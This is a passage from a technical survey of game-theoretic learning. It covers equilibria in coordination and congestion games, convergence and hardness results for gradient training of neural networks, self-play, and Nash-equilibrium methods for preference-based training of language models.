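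Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that almost every starting point where the players use the same non-equilibrium policy leads to this two-step cycle. When the bins have different cost functions, some games have cycles of every length, as well as uncountably many starting points from which play is chaotic and never settles into a cycle.

Multiplying each probability by 1 − εc instead of (1 − ε)^c prevents this, because the potential then improves at every step until play reaches a fixed point. In every congestion game, where a resource's cost depends on how many players use it, players who start with some probability on every action converge to an equilibrium. Their step sizes can be constant and can differ between players, as long as 1 − εc stays positive. In the two-bin example, a step size just below the limit takes both players from 0.6 to almost exactly ½ in one step. Both versions have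 the same regret guarantee when the step size shrinks over time, so one can't tell from that guarantee alone which version will converge with a constant step size.

### The climbing game

A process that always reaches an equilibrium may still reach a poor one. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrates this with the climbing game. Each cell shows the payoff both players receive.

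| | Second player: 1 | Second player: 2 | Second player: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First player: 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First player: 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At the start of learning, each player faces a partner that chooses almost at random. Against a uniformly random partner, the average payoffs for actions 1, 2 and 3 are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 for the first player, and −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 for the second. Both therefore choose action 3 and receive 5. The first player can then raise the payoff to 6 by switching to action 2, after which the second player can raise it to 7 by also switching to action 2. Neither player can then raise the payoff by switching alone. A player that tries action 1 alone lowers the payoff from 7 to −30, so neither will discover by itself that both would receive 11 if they chose action 1 together.

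Exploration by the partner helps only if the partner explores a great deal. If the second player mixes actions 1 and 2, the first player does best with action 1 only when the second player chooses action 1 more than 73 per cent of the time. Below that, action 2 or the safe action 3 does better. With the roles reversed, the threshold is 77 per cent.

Claus and Boutilier tested this game with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Their learners chose actions with higher estimates more often and explored less over time. They first settled at a reward of 5, then moved to 6 and finally to 7, where they stayed. Some learners estimated only the value of their own actions, while others also observed their partner's actions and estimated the value of every pair. The extra information made little difference, because those learners still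 chose whatever did best against their partner's past behaviour.

Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that, for both kinds of learner, the probability of playing a pure equilibrium approaches 1 if the learners keep trying every action, exploration fades, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. They warn that this guarantee may have little practical value in complicated games, because each further move towards an equilibrium takes longer as exploration fades.

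### What decides which equilibrium the players reach

The starting point often decides which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose the players in the 10/2 game start by choosing A with probabilities p and q, then adjust them by small gradient steps. They reach A-A if p + q starts above 1/3 and B-B if it starts below. If both starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, about 94 per cent of starts lead to A-A, the better equilibrium.

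Penalties for miscoordination make reaching A-A less likely. If a mismatch gives a reward of −30 instead of 0, the boundary rises to p + q = 8/9, and only about 60 per cent of random starts lead to A-A, although neither equilibrium's payoff has changed. A developer can improve the odds by restarting several times and using the shared reward to pick the best run. With five independent starts, at least one reaches A-A about 99 per cent of the time.

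In another game studied by Claus and Boutilier, both players receive 10 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 3, and 2 if they both choose action 2. They receive a penalty k if one chooses action 1 and the other action 3, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses at random, action 2 has the highest expected reward whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, the learners almost always settled on action 2. They reached the reward of 10 more often as k got closer to 0.

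The outcome also depends on how the players explore. Claus and Boutilier tried an optimistic rule that rates each action by the most it could earn with a cooperative partner. In the climbing game, this rule would favour action 1 for both players. In the penalty game it did badly, because it rates actions 1 and 3 equally and gives the players no way to agree on one of them. Weighting the best possible payoff by the estimated chance that the partner would match it fixed this, and the learners reached 10 in every reported trial. Combining the best possible payoff with the expected one also worked, with smaller losses during learning. The experiments were small and preliminary, and these rules require players to see each other's actions and to accept an immediate loss for a possible later gain, which ordinary best-response learning never does.

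### Games with states

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends potentials to tasks with several steps. It defines a Markov potential game as a stochastic game with one function that changes by the same amount as a player's total discounted reward whenever that player alone changes its policy. Games in which all players receive the same reward in every state belong to this class, but a game that has a separate potential in each state may not.

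They also give an example of a game that is not a potential game as a whole, even though each of its states is one. One player receives 2 in the first state and the other receives 2 in the second, whatever they do, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But the game stays in the same state if the players' actions match and moves to the other if they differ, so the players are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state.

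When each player in a Markov potential game separately runs policy gradient on its own reward, the combined effect is the same as gradient ascent on the potential. Leonardos and colleagues prove that if the players know their exact gradients, at least one of the policy pairs they reach within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² is an ε-approximate equilibrium. If they estimate the gradients from sampled play, the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64 instead of 4.

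The constants are large. With two players, ten states, ten actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula for exact gradients gives about 29 billion steps, even with the remaining constants set to 1. The formula contains 1/(1 − γ)⁵, so raising γ to 0.99 multiplies the number of steps by more than 100,000. These are upper bounds, and actual learning may be much faster.

Fictitious play extends to games with states as well. In the procedure of Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games*, the players track the average of past actions in each state and an estimate of the future reward from each state. In the current state s, each player chooses the action that maximises

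(1 − δ) × (current reward) + δ × (expected estimate for the next state),

given its partner's average behaviour in s. Here δ is the discount factor. With a shared reward, the players almost surely converge to the set of equilibria in which each player's action probabilities depend only on the current state. The proof resembles the calculation for a single state. The payoff mostly rises, and the errors from moving at the same time shrink like 1/n², so their sum is finite.

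When players share one reward, Baudin and Laraki do not need the two learning speeds they use for opposed rewards. The players must know the rules of the game, and play must be able to reach every state from every other, whatever the players do. A version that updates all states at once does not need the second condition, but it is a way to compute an equilibrium rather than to learn during play. Baudin and Laraki give no bound on the speed of convergence for shared rewards.

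### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

When the payoff table of a shared-reward game is written out, a computer can find an equilibrium by reading each entry once and picking the largest, which is the team optimum. For two language models the table would have 10^10,000 entries, so training instead searches for a point where no small change in the policies raises the reward.

Finding such a point can be hard in general. The problem belongs to a class called CLS, for "continuous local search", which contains problems that an algorithm can solve by following small improvements to a continuous function, although this may take an enormous number of steps. In 2021, John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani proved that finding a point where gradient descent stops is among the hardest problems in CLS, even for a smooth function of two variables. They also proved that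 CLS consists of the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS, two older classes. PPAD includes the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and PLS covers local search among discrete options.

No known algorithm solves the hardest problems in CLS in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description and the number of digits of accuracy. Gradient ascent takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to reach accuracy ε, so each further digit multiplies the number of steps by 100. The hardness result therefore does not rule out gradient ascent reaching one or two digits of accuracy in reasonable time.

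Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the reward table is written out, if both players must use the same policy. Abheek Ghosh and Hollender proved in 2024 that finding such an equilibrium in a symmetric two-player game with a shared reward is as hard as any problem in CLS. Self-play between two copies of one model with no assigned roles imposes the same restriction. The restriction can also lower the best achievable reward. In the two-bin game, players with identical policies collide at least half the time, while different policies would let them avoid every collision.

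### Joint control

If one controller chose both players' actions, the poor equilibria would disappear. The controller would assign a probability to each pair of actions, and the expected payoff would be linear in those probabilities, so every local maximum would achieve the team optimum.

Suppose that both players of the climbing game play action 2, for a payoff of 7, and consider moving 10 per cent of their probability to action 1. A joint controller can move it directly to the outcome where both play action 1, which has a payoff of 11, so the expected payoff rises to 7.4. If the two players make this change independently, they often choose different actions, and their expected payoff falls to 0.38. Each would have to move more than about 95 per cent of their probability in a single step for the expected payoff to exceed 7.

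In games with states, a joint controller faces an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem. Leonardos and colleagues point out that all optimal policies in such a problem have the same value, whereas equilibria between separate players can differ in value. In theory, policy gradient that uses exact gradients and adjusts the probabilities directly then leads to the best achievable reward, not just to a point where neither player can improve alone.

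The drawback of a joint controller is that it has many more probabilities to adjust. Two players with N actions each have 2N between them, while the controller has N². Without KL penalties, some team optimum is always a pure pair of actions, so the controller only has to coordinate the players during training, and afterwards each can carry out its own part separately. This requires both players to have the same information, because otherwise the best joint plan may depend on facts that one of them won't have when it acts.

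## Which guarantees survive when the players are neural networks?

The convergence theorems for zero-sum and identical-interest games assume that a player can set the probability of each action separately. Training a language model changes only its weights, and each weight affects the probabilities of many completions at once. Training with a shared reward keeps more of its guarantees than training with opposed rewards, because small gradient steps still raise a shared reward however the policies are parameterized.

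### What the theorems assume

A model's expected reward is linear in its completion probabilities, whatever network produces them, so a preference game between two networks is still an ordinary zero-sum game over policies. But the probabilities are a complicated function of the weights that training adjusts, so the payoff is neither linear nor concave in those weights. Researchers call this hidden convexity.

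The other assumptions fail mainly because meeting them would take too much compute. Training computes rewards for only a few sampled completions. Another training run has to approximate the best response instead of an exact computation. Developers usually keep the final model instead of an average of policies, and a network of fixed size cannot represent every policy.

| Assumption | What it does in the proofs | Cost of failure with opposed rewards | Cost of failure with a shared reward |
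|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff linear in each player's own policy | Links low regret to a small Nash gap, and ensures that a player with no small gain has no large one | Training can cycle, or stop at a pair with no worst-case guarantee | The reward still rises, but training can stop where one player could gain alone |
| Exact payoffs for all actions | Lets each update compare every action | The number of steps grows with the number of actions instead of its logarithm | Noisy steps can lower the reward, and the known bounds rise from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁶ |
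| Exact best responses | Drive fictitious play and measure the Nash gap | The measured gap is too small, so the worst case is worse than it appears | Players may stop although one of them could still raise the reward |
| Usable averages | Turn low regret into an equilibrium policy | Low regret gives the final policy no guarantee | Often nothing, because averaging can lower a shared reward |
| A policy class that contains every policy | Ensures that an equilibrium exists and that its guarantee covers every opponent | An equilibrium may not exist, and any guarantee covers only opponents in the class | An equilibrium still exists, but it may earn less than the team optimum |

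A limited policy class can rule out an equilibrium only when rewards are opposed. With a shared reward, the best pair of policies that the networks can produce is an equilibrium among those policies, by the same argument as for the team optimum. Such a pair exists if the weights are bounded and the payoff is continuous.

### Opposed rewards without an equilibrium

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give a simple game with no equilibrium. One player chooses a number x between 0 and 1 to make (x − y)² small, and the other chooses y in the same range to make it large. The first player always wants to match y, and the second always wants to move away from x. If the first player commits first, it can hold (x − y)² to ¼ by choosing ½. If the second player commits first, its opponent copies y and (x − y)² is 0.

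Randomising restores the equilibrium. If the second player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the first can do no better than choosing ½, and the payoff is ¼ regardless of who commits first. A network that outputs a single number cannot randomise. Language models sample their completions, but a model of limited size may still be unable to produce the mixture that an equilibrium requires.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, for general smooth payoffs, it is NP-hard to decide whether an approximate equilibrium exists. They therefore study a weaker goal called a local equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a point always exists if δ is below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. But a player may still gain much more from a larger move. In the game above, x = y = ½ is a local equilibrium. Moving y by 0.1 gains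 the second player only 0.01, but moving it to 0 would gain 0.25.

Finding a local equilibrium can also be hard. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Their proof relied on constraints that tied each player's choices to the other's, which separate networks do not face. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-hard without such constraints, when every parameter can vary freely between 0 and 1. Earlier proofs for general games made one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by imitating, the other gains by avoiding imitation. The new proof instead combines two hard problems so that any local equilibrium solves at least one of them.

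Unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can therefore find a local equilibrium in every such game in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. With a shared reward, gradient ascent reaches a gradient of size ε in about 1/ε² steps. Daskalakis and colleagues explain the difference by following a path along which the players take turns improving their own payoffs. A shared reward rises all along the path, so its level shows how far the players have come. With opposed rewards, the payoff goes up when one player moves and down when the other does, so the same values keep recurring and the path can return to its start.

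These are worst-case results about arbitrary smooth payoffs. Games between language models have more structure, because the payoff is linear in the policies, but gradient training on the weights does not automatically benefit from that structure.

### Cycles and false equilibria

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study players whose weights pass through a smooth function to produce a policy. The policies then play an ordinary zero-sum game. In matching pennies, for example, each player could have a single weight θ and show heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Let p and q be the two probabilities. If both players follow their gradients in infinitely small steps, the quantity

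1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q))

never changes. It is 8 at the equilibrium, where p = q = ½. A run that starts at p = 0.75 and q = 0.5 has a value of about 9.33, so it can never reach the equilibrium. Instead, both probabilities swing between 0.25 and 0.75 forever. With steps of finite size, the quantity grows and the players move further away.

Flokas and colleagues prove that when each player has two actions and the equilibrium is mixed, such cycles occur from every "safe" start. A start is safe if each network could reach its equilibrium probability from there by steadily raising or lowering its output. From these starts, the time averages of the probabilities converge to the equilibrium. With more actions, if a separate logistic function controls each probability, almost every run shows Poincaré recurrence, as with multiplicative weights in continuous time.

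From other starts, training can stop at points that are not equilibria of the game between policies. Suppose that, as the weights vary, the first player's probability of heads has a local peak at 0.4 and the second player's has one at 0.8. The first player wins when the coins match, and the second wins when they differ. While the first favours tails and the second favours heads, each gains by showing heads more often, so both probabilities climb to their peaks and stop. The first player then earns −0.12 on average, although it would earn 0.6 by always showing heads, and the Nash gap is 0.8. Flokas and colleagues show that for suitable networks, such false equilibria attract a whole region of starting weights, whether the training steps are infinitely small or finite.

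### Players of limited capacity

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) give a more encouraging result about the existence of equilibria, in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*. They observe that a large network can contain several smaller ones and reproduce a mixture of their outputs, so the set of policies that large networks can represent is nearly convex, as a minimax theorem requires.

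Up to a logarithmic factor, an ε-approximate equilibrium between networks with m weights needs a mixture of about m/ε² of them, and a single network that contains them all has about m²/ε² weights. Some pair of networks with p weights each therefore forms an approximate equilibrium against any opponents with about ε√p weights. If we ignore the logarithm and set the remaining constants to 1, then for p = 10 billion and ε = 0.01 the guarantee covers opponents with about 1,000 weights. The theorem therefore guarantees little against opponents with close to p weights.

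It also applies only to fully connected networks that turn a single random number into an action. A language model could instead reproduce a random choice among several checkpoints by averaging their next-token probabilities, with each checkpoint weighted by how likely it is to have written the text so far. But the model would need enough capacity to imitate all of them.

The theorem does not show that training finds the equilibrium. Gidel and colleagues tested whether it does in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their armies among battlefields. They used a smooth version with three battlefields and trained two small networks by gradient descent-ascent, in which each player follows the gradient of its own payoff. To measure how exploitable the trained player was, they computed a best response to 5,000 of its sampled strategies. Over 40 runs, the player became less exploitable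 by this measure. The general hardness results do not rule out such a success for gradient training in one small game.

### From a zero gradient to an equilibrium

If the payoff is smooth, small gradient steps on a shared reward still reach a point where the gradient is small. But with neural networks, even a point with zero gradient need not be an equilibrium. Suppose that in the 10/2 coordination game, each player's probability of choosing A, as a function of its network's weights, has a local peak at 0.4. Each player gains from choosing A more often, so training can move both to their peaks, where they stop and earn 2.32. Either player would earn 4 by always choosing A while the other stayed at 0.4. Random noise helps players leave a saddle point, but this point is a local maximum in the weights, so small disturbances do not move them away from it.

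When the players adjust action probabilities directly, a property called gradient domination rules this out. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* states it for games with states:

largest gain from changing policy alone ≤ C × largest gain predicted by the gradient.

The right side is the gradient's estimate of the effect of every possible policy change. If that estimate shows no gain from any change, no player can gain, and the pair is an equilibrium. In a game with one state, C is 1 because the payoff is linear. With several states, C is the largest ratio between how often two sets of policies visit the same state. C is finite only if every policy has a nonzero probability of visiting every state.

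In text generation, C depends on how we describe the game. If each completion is one action, C is 1, but the game has 10^5000 actions. If each token is an action and the text so far is the state, C is infinite, because a policy that always begins with "Yes" never reaches any text that begins with "No".

Leonardos and colleagues point out that the property holds for each player separately but not for the players jointly. This is why the gradient can vanish at B-B.

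A network can lose the property even for a single player. The network's Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights. By the chain rule, the gradient in the weights is the transpose of J times the gradient in the outputs. If no small change in the weights can move the outputs in a useful direction, the weight gradient is zero even though the output gradient is not. The smallest singular value of J, σ, measures how much a small change in the weights can move the outputs in the direction that is hardest to move. The weight gradient is at least σ times the size of the output gradient, so when σ is above zero, the weight gradient is zero only if the output gradient is too. At the peaks of 0.4 in the coordination game, σ is zero.

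### Slow learning with softmax

Even without false peaks, learning can be slow because of the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities. With two actions, it reduces to the logistic function used above. If A earns Δ more than B, the gradient of the payoff in θ is

Δp(1 − p),

where p is the probability of A. When p starts near 0, the number of steps needed to raise it to ½ is roughly 1/(Δp) divided by the step size. Once p is close to 1, the remaining probability of B shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

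In the earlier example from the 10/2 game, the two players choose A with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001. With a step size of 0.1, the second player needs about 1,000 gradient steps to raise its probability of A to ½. If it started at one in a million, it would need about a million steps, and it would get there only if the first player stayed at A. If both players learn from that start, the first earns almost nothing from A and starts to favour B after roughly 5,000 steps, so the pair ends up at B-B. A good completion that the reference model almost never writes can therefore stay rare for most of a training run. With opposed rewards, cycling players spend a long time near pure policies because of the same flat regions.

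Natural policy gradient rescales each step to correct for this flatness. For a softmax over a list of actions, it is the same as multiplicative weights, and it takes the second player from 0.001 to ½ in about seven steps of the same nominal size. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023) proves that, in games with a potential, the method's Nash gap, averaged over the run, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The theorem requires exact gradients, and according to the paper, the method fails on a zero-sum game as simple as Tic-Tac-Toe.

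*Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* shows that the weights may not settle even when the policy converges and the payoffs are regularised. For example, each update can add the same constant to every action's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged while the scores grow without limit. This can destabilise training when a network has to produce the scores.

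### Convergence for very wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove what is, to their knowledge, the first global convergence guarantee for opposed games between two-layer networks. Their approach is to keep σ above zero throughout training. The first player minimises, and the second maximises,

I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G),

where F and G are the two networks' outputs on a fixed set of n inputs. The shared term I₂ is linear in each player's outputs. I₁ and I₃ act like KL penalties, because each depends on only one player's outputs. They must be strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as much as a parabola with curvature μ.

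This hidden convexity gives a form of gradient domination called the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. While the other player stays fixed, each player's possible gain is at most

(size of its weight gradient)² / (2μσ²).

A point where both gradients are zero is then an equilibrium. But if σ falls by a factor of 10, the bound becomes 100 times weaker, and if σ reaches zero, the bound disappears. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that σ often comes close to zero in real networks during training.

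The algorithm is alternating gradient descent-ascent. The first player takes a step, and the second then computes its gradient using the first player's new weights. In the opposed xy game, simultaneous steps spiral outwards, while alternating steps stay on a closed curve around the equilibrium. Alternation removes the outward drift but does not produce convergence by itself. The strongly convex terms move the players toward the equilibrium.

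The proof has four steps:

1. If the networks are wide enough and start from suitably scaled random weights, σ is very likely to be well above zero.
2. Because J changes smoothly with the weights, σ stays above zero within some distance R of the starting weights.
3. As long as σ stays above zero, a weighted sum of two terms, one for each player's distance from optimal play, shrinks by a constant factor per step. The steps shrink with it, so the total distance that the weights travel is finite.
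4. For wide enough networks, this total distance is less than R, so training never leaves the region where the argument holds.

The players then approach an equilibrium exponentially fast, so each additional digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that their argument works partly because training starts fairly close to an equilibrium. They also assume that an equilibrium exists.

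The main cost is width. Up to logarithmic factors, each network needs a number of hidden units proportional to

μ² n³/d,

where d is the number of inputs to the network. With 10,000 training samples and 1,000 inputs, n³/d is a billion. A network with a billion hidden units and 1,000 inputs has a trillion weights in its first layer alone. Doubling the number of samples multiplies the required width by eight. For training a single network without an opponent, the comparable requirement grows only in proportion to n. A smaller μ reduces the required width, but the bound on the number of steps contains a factor of 1/μ³. These are sufficient conditions, so narrower networks may also converge, but the paper contains no experiments to test this.

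Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also study a game in which the networks stay fixed and the players choose their inputs, as in an adversarial attack. They prove convergence for networks with suitable random weights. An attack on a language model differs because the model has trained weights and the attacker chooses discrete tokens.

### What a transformer breaks

The theorem's conditions differ from those of a transformer that learns from sampled rewards in almost every respect.

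| | Convergence theorem | Transformer with sampled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer and a linear output | Many layers, attention and a softmax output |
| Starting weights | Random | Usually pretrained |
| Data | The same n inputs at every step | New completions at every step |
| Gradients | Exact | Estimated from samples |
| Shared term | Linear in each network's outputs | Not linear in next-token probabilities |
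| Penalty | Strongly convex, with bounded curvature | KL divergence, whose curvature has no limit near probability zero |
| Updates | Strict alternation with prescribed step sizes | Adaptive step sizes and varied schedules |

The shared term is the most basic problem. If a completion earns 1 only when both of its tokens are correct, its expected reward is the product of two token probabilities, which is not concave. A developer could treat the probabilities of whole completions as the outputs, which makes the reward linear and therefore concave. But there are 10^5000 completions, and even a network with a trillion weights can move their probabilities in at most a trillion independent directions at once. The smallest singular value σ is therefore zero, and the bound on each player's possible gain no longer applies. Training may still work, because a model only needs to move its policy in directions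 that improve its reward, but the theorem's conditions don't ensure that it can.

Estimating gradients from sampled rewards adds noise. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* analyses Reinforce, which multiplies the reward from a run by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. When the parameters are the action probabilities, this gradient estimate is correct on average, but its variance can grow without limit as any probability approaches zero. Mixing in some uniformly random actions limits the variance but biases the estimate. For a language model, this would mean sometimes writing random tokens. Using a softmax to produce the probabilities avoids the unlimited variance, but the model still seldom learns from completions it rarely samples.

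The same paper proves that learning with these estimates is likely to converge if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that attracts nearby policies. In the coordination game, both A-A and B-B attract nearby policies, so the result does not guarantee that learning reaches the better one. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies does not attract nearby policies, because the players' gradients rotate around it instead of pointing towards it.

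Some theory combines sampling with function approximation. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022), Ding, Wei and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/ε⁵ on the number of samples needed in games with a potential, even if there are infinitely many states. They also identify methods that converge in both zero-sum and cooperative games without the players knowing which kind they are playing. But Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis observe that theory on function approximation has mostly concerned linear models, not deep networks.

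### One network in both roles

In self-play, one set of weights often produces both players' policies. If the game is zero-sum and symmetric, as a preference game is, and an equilibrium exists within the policy class, then there is also an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. By symmetry, if (x, y) is an equilibrium, so is (y, x). The equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so (x, x) is also an equilibrium.

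Training still has to treat the two copies as separate players. A policy always wins half its comparisons against itself, so the gradient of that win rate is zero for every network. Self-play methods therefore hold the opponent fixed when they compute a gradient, or they reward each copy's completions separately. Neither approach prevents cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, a shared policy that favours rock moves towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. For general payoffs, *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that, even when the payoff is quadratic, it is PPAD-complete to find a point where both players use the same parameters and neither can gain from a small change.

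Shared weights can also stop training when the two roles differ. Suppose one weight c sets both players' choices in the opposed xy game, so that x = y = c. The first role's gradient pushes c up by c, and the second role's pushes it down by the same amount. The two cancel, so c never moves, even at c = 1, where the Nash gap is 2. If the network also has a weight a that affects only the first role, so that x = c + a and y = c, the players can move again. But they circle x = y = 0 instead of reaching it, and simultaneous steps of finite size take them further away. An attacker and a defender that share a network therefore need some separate capacity to respond to each other, although this alone does not make training converge.

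With a shared reward, the two roles' gradients add up to the gradient of the common reward, so small steps still raise it. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that if players in symmetric roles use the same policy, any local optimum among such shared policies is an equilibrium. Suppose one player could gain g by switching to some action while the other kept the shared policy. If both players moved a small fraction ε of their probability to that action, the reward would rise by about 2εg, with a correction of order ε² for the cases in which both switch, so the shared policy could not have been a local optimum. The guarantee applies to a network only if adjusting its weights can make such small changes to its policy.

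The equilibrium may still be worse than what the players could achieve with policies that differ from each other, and Emmons and colleagues find large classes of games in which it is unstable when both players change together. In the two-bin game, for example, players using the best shared policy collide in 50 per cent of rounds. If one player chooses the first bin with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, they collide in only 48 per cent. One network can learn a different policy for each player if its prompt specifies which player it is. But the exact gradient is zero while both players choose each bin half the time, so some noise has to separate them first.

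## What has been shown for language models trained to win preference comparisons?

In a preference game, two models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better reply, and each model's payoff is its probability of winning. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed training models toward the equilibrium of this game, an approach they called "Nash learning from human feedback". Several algorithms provably reach this equilibrium, or the equilibrium of the same game with KL penalties, but most of the proofs assume that training can set the probability of every reply separately. Experiments on language models mainly report win rates against a few chosen rivals, which are much weaker evidence of equilibrium than a small Nash gap.

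### Why the equilibrium wins at least half the time

The preference game is symmetric, because both players choose from the same replies and face the same judge. If either player commits to a policy, the other can copy it and win half the comparisons, so neither can secure more than one half. By the minimax theorem, the shares the two players can secure add up to one, so each can secure exactly one half, which is the value of the game. An equilibrium policy secures this value, so it wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) call this property "robust alignment" in *COMAL*. It holds only for comparisons made by the same judge.

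Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, a, b and c, and that a beats b in 90 per cent of comparisons, b beats c in 80 per cent, and c beats a in 60 per cent.

| Win rate of | Against a | Against b | Against c | Against a random reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| b | 10% | 50% | 80% | 47% |
| c | 60% | 20% | 50% | 43% |

Each of these loses to some other reply more than half the time, so no pure policy is an equilibrium. If the opponent plays a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r, always choosing a wins with probability 0.5 + 0.4q − 0.1r, and always choosing b wins with probability 0.5 + 0.3r − 0.4p. Setting both to 0.5 gives r = 4q and p = 3q, so the equilibrium plays a, b and c with probabilities 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. Every reply, and every mixture of replies, wins exactly half its comparisons against this equilibrium. The equilibrium plays c most often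 because c is the only reply that beats a, even though c does worst against a random reply.

The standard alternative to the game gives each reply a single score. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the probability that one reply beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. These preferences cannot form a cycle. The reply with the highest score beats every other reply more than half the time, so always giving that reply is both the equilibrium of the game and the way to maximise the score.

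With KL penalties, the two solutions differ. Maximising a score r minus the penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). In the equilibrium of the penalised game, the factor is e^(w/β), where w is the reply's win rate against the equilibrium policy. Because a win rate cannot exceed 1, a higher score hardly raises the equilibrium probability of a reply that already wins nearly every comparison.

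The case for the game therefore depends on how often preferences form cycles. Cycles can arise even when each person has a consistent ranking. If one third of people rank the replies a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if everyone has one, the three win rates can add up to at most 2. In the earlier example they add up to 2.3, so at least 30 per cent of people would need cyclic preferences of their own. In the three-reply game that Liu and colleagues use to test algorithms, the rates are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which would require at least 60 per cent. An automated judge is not subject to this limit, because its verdicts need not come from any set of rankings.

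### Algorithms for the penalised game

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a geometric mixture of its current policy and the reference model. Each reply's probability in the mixture is proportional to a weighted product of its probabilities under the two. The update raises the probability of replies that beat the mixture. The last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium, at a polynomial rate according to *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* by Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues. Sampling from the mixture is slow, and Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

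Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), which Yuheng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs samples only from the current model. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes pairs of replies to each prompt.
2. The judge picks a winner in each pair.
3. Training fits a new model by least squares. For each pair, the target for the logarithm of the winner's probability divided by the loser's is ηβ times its value under the reference model, plus (1 − ηβ) times its value under the current model, plus η/2.

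With enough samples, the best fit is exactly one step of multiplicative weights on the penalised game, with step size η. Liu and colleagues prove that each such step multiplies the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ/2, if η is at most β/(β² + ½). At β = 0.01, the largest allowed step size is about 0.02, and the bound then guarantees that the divergence halves within about 6,900 steps.

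The theorem does not describe actual training. In one of the language-model settings that Liu and colleagues tested, the step size η was 500 and β was about 0.0007. For that β, the theorem allows a step size of at most 0.0013. If one reply's win rate were 0.1 higher than another's, an exact step with η = 500 would multiply the odds of choosing it over the other by about e^50. A few epochs of training change the odds far less than that, so they do not complete the exact step.

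The penalised equilibrium also does not guarantee winning at least 50 per cent of comparisons against every opponent. In the three-reply example, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each reply a probability of one third, it plays a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. An opponent that always chooses a wins 52.7 per cent of comparisons against it. The shortfall is small because the reference model already produces every reply often. If instead β = 0.01 and an excellent reply beats everything else but has a reference probability of e^(−60), winning every comparison multiplies that reply's probability by about e^50 relative to an average reply. The penalised equilibrium therefore still produces it only about once in 22,000 attempts.

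A model may also never discover such a reply, because the judge compares only what the model writes. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a game in which INPO's Nash gap stays above a fixed constant until the number of samples approaches the order of e^(1/(4β)). At β = 0.01, that is about 70 billion. Their own algorithm, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), adds a second policy, the explorer, whose job is to find informative replies. In each round:

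1. ENPO collects pairs with one reply from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates how often each reply beats the current policy.
2. It fits a new policy to these estimates, with an extra term that keeps the new policy close to the current one.
3. It chooses a new explorer that writes replies on which the new policy could differ most from some alternative policy, relative to how well the data so far rule out that difference.

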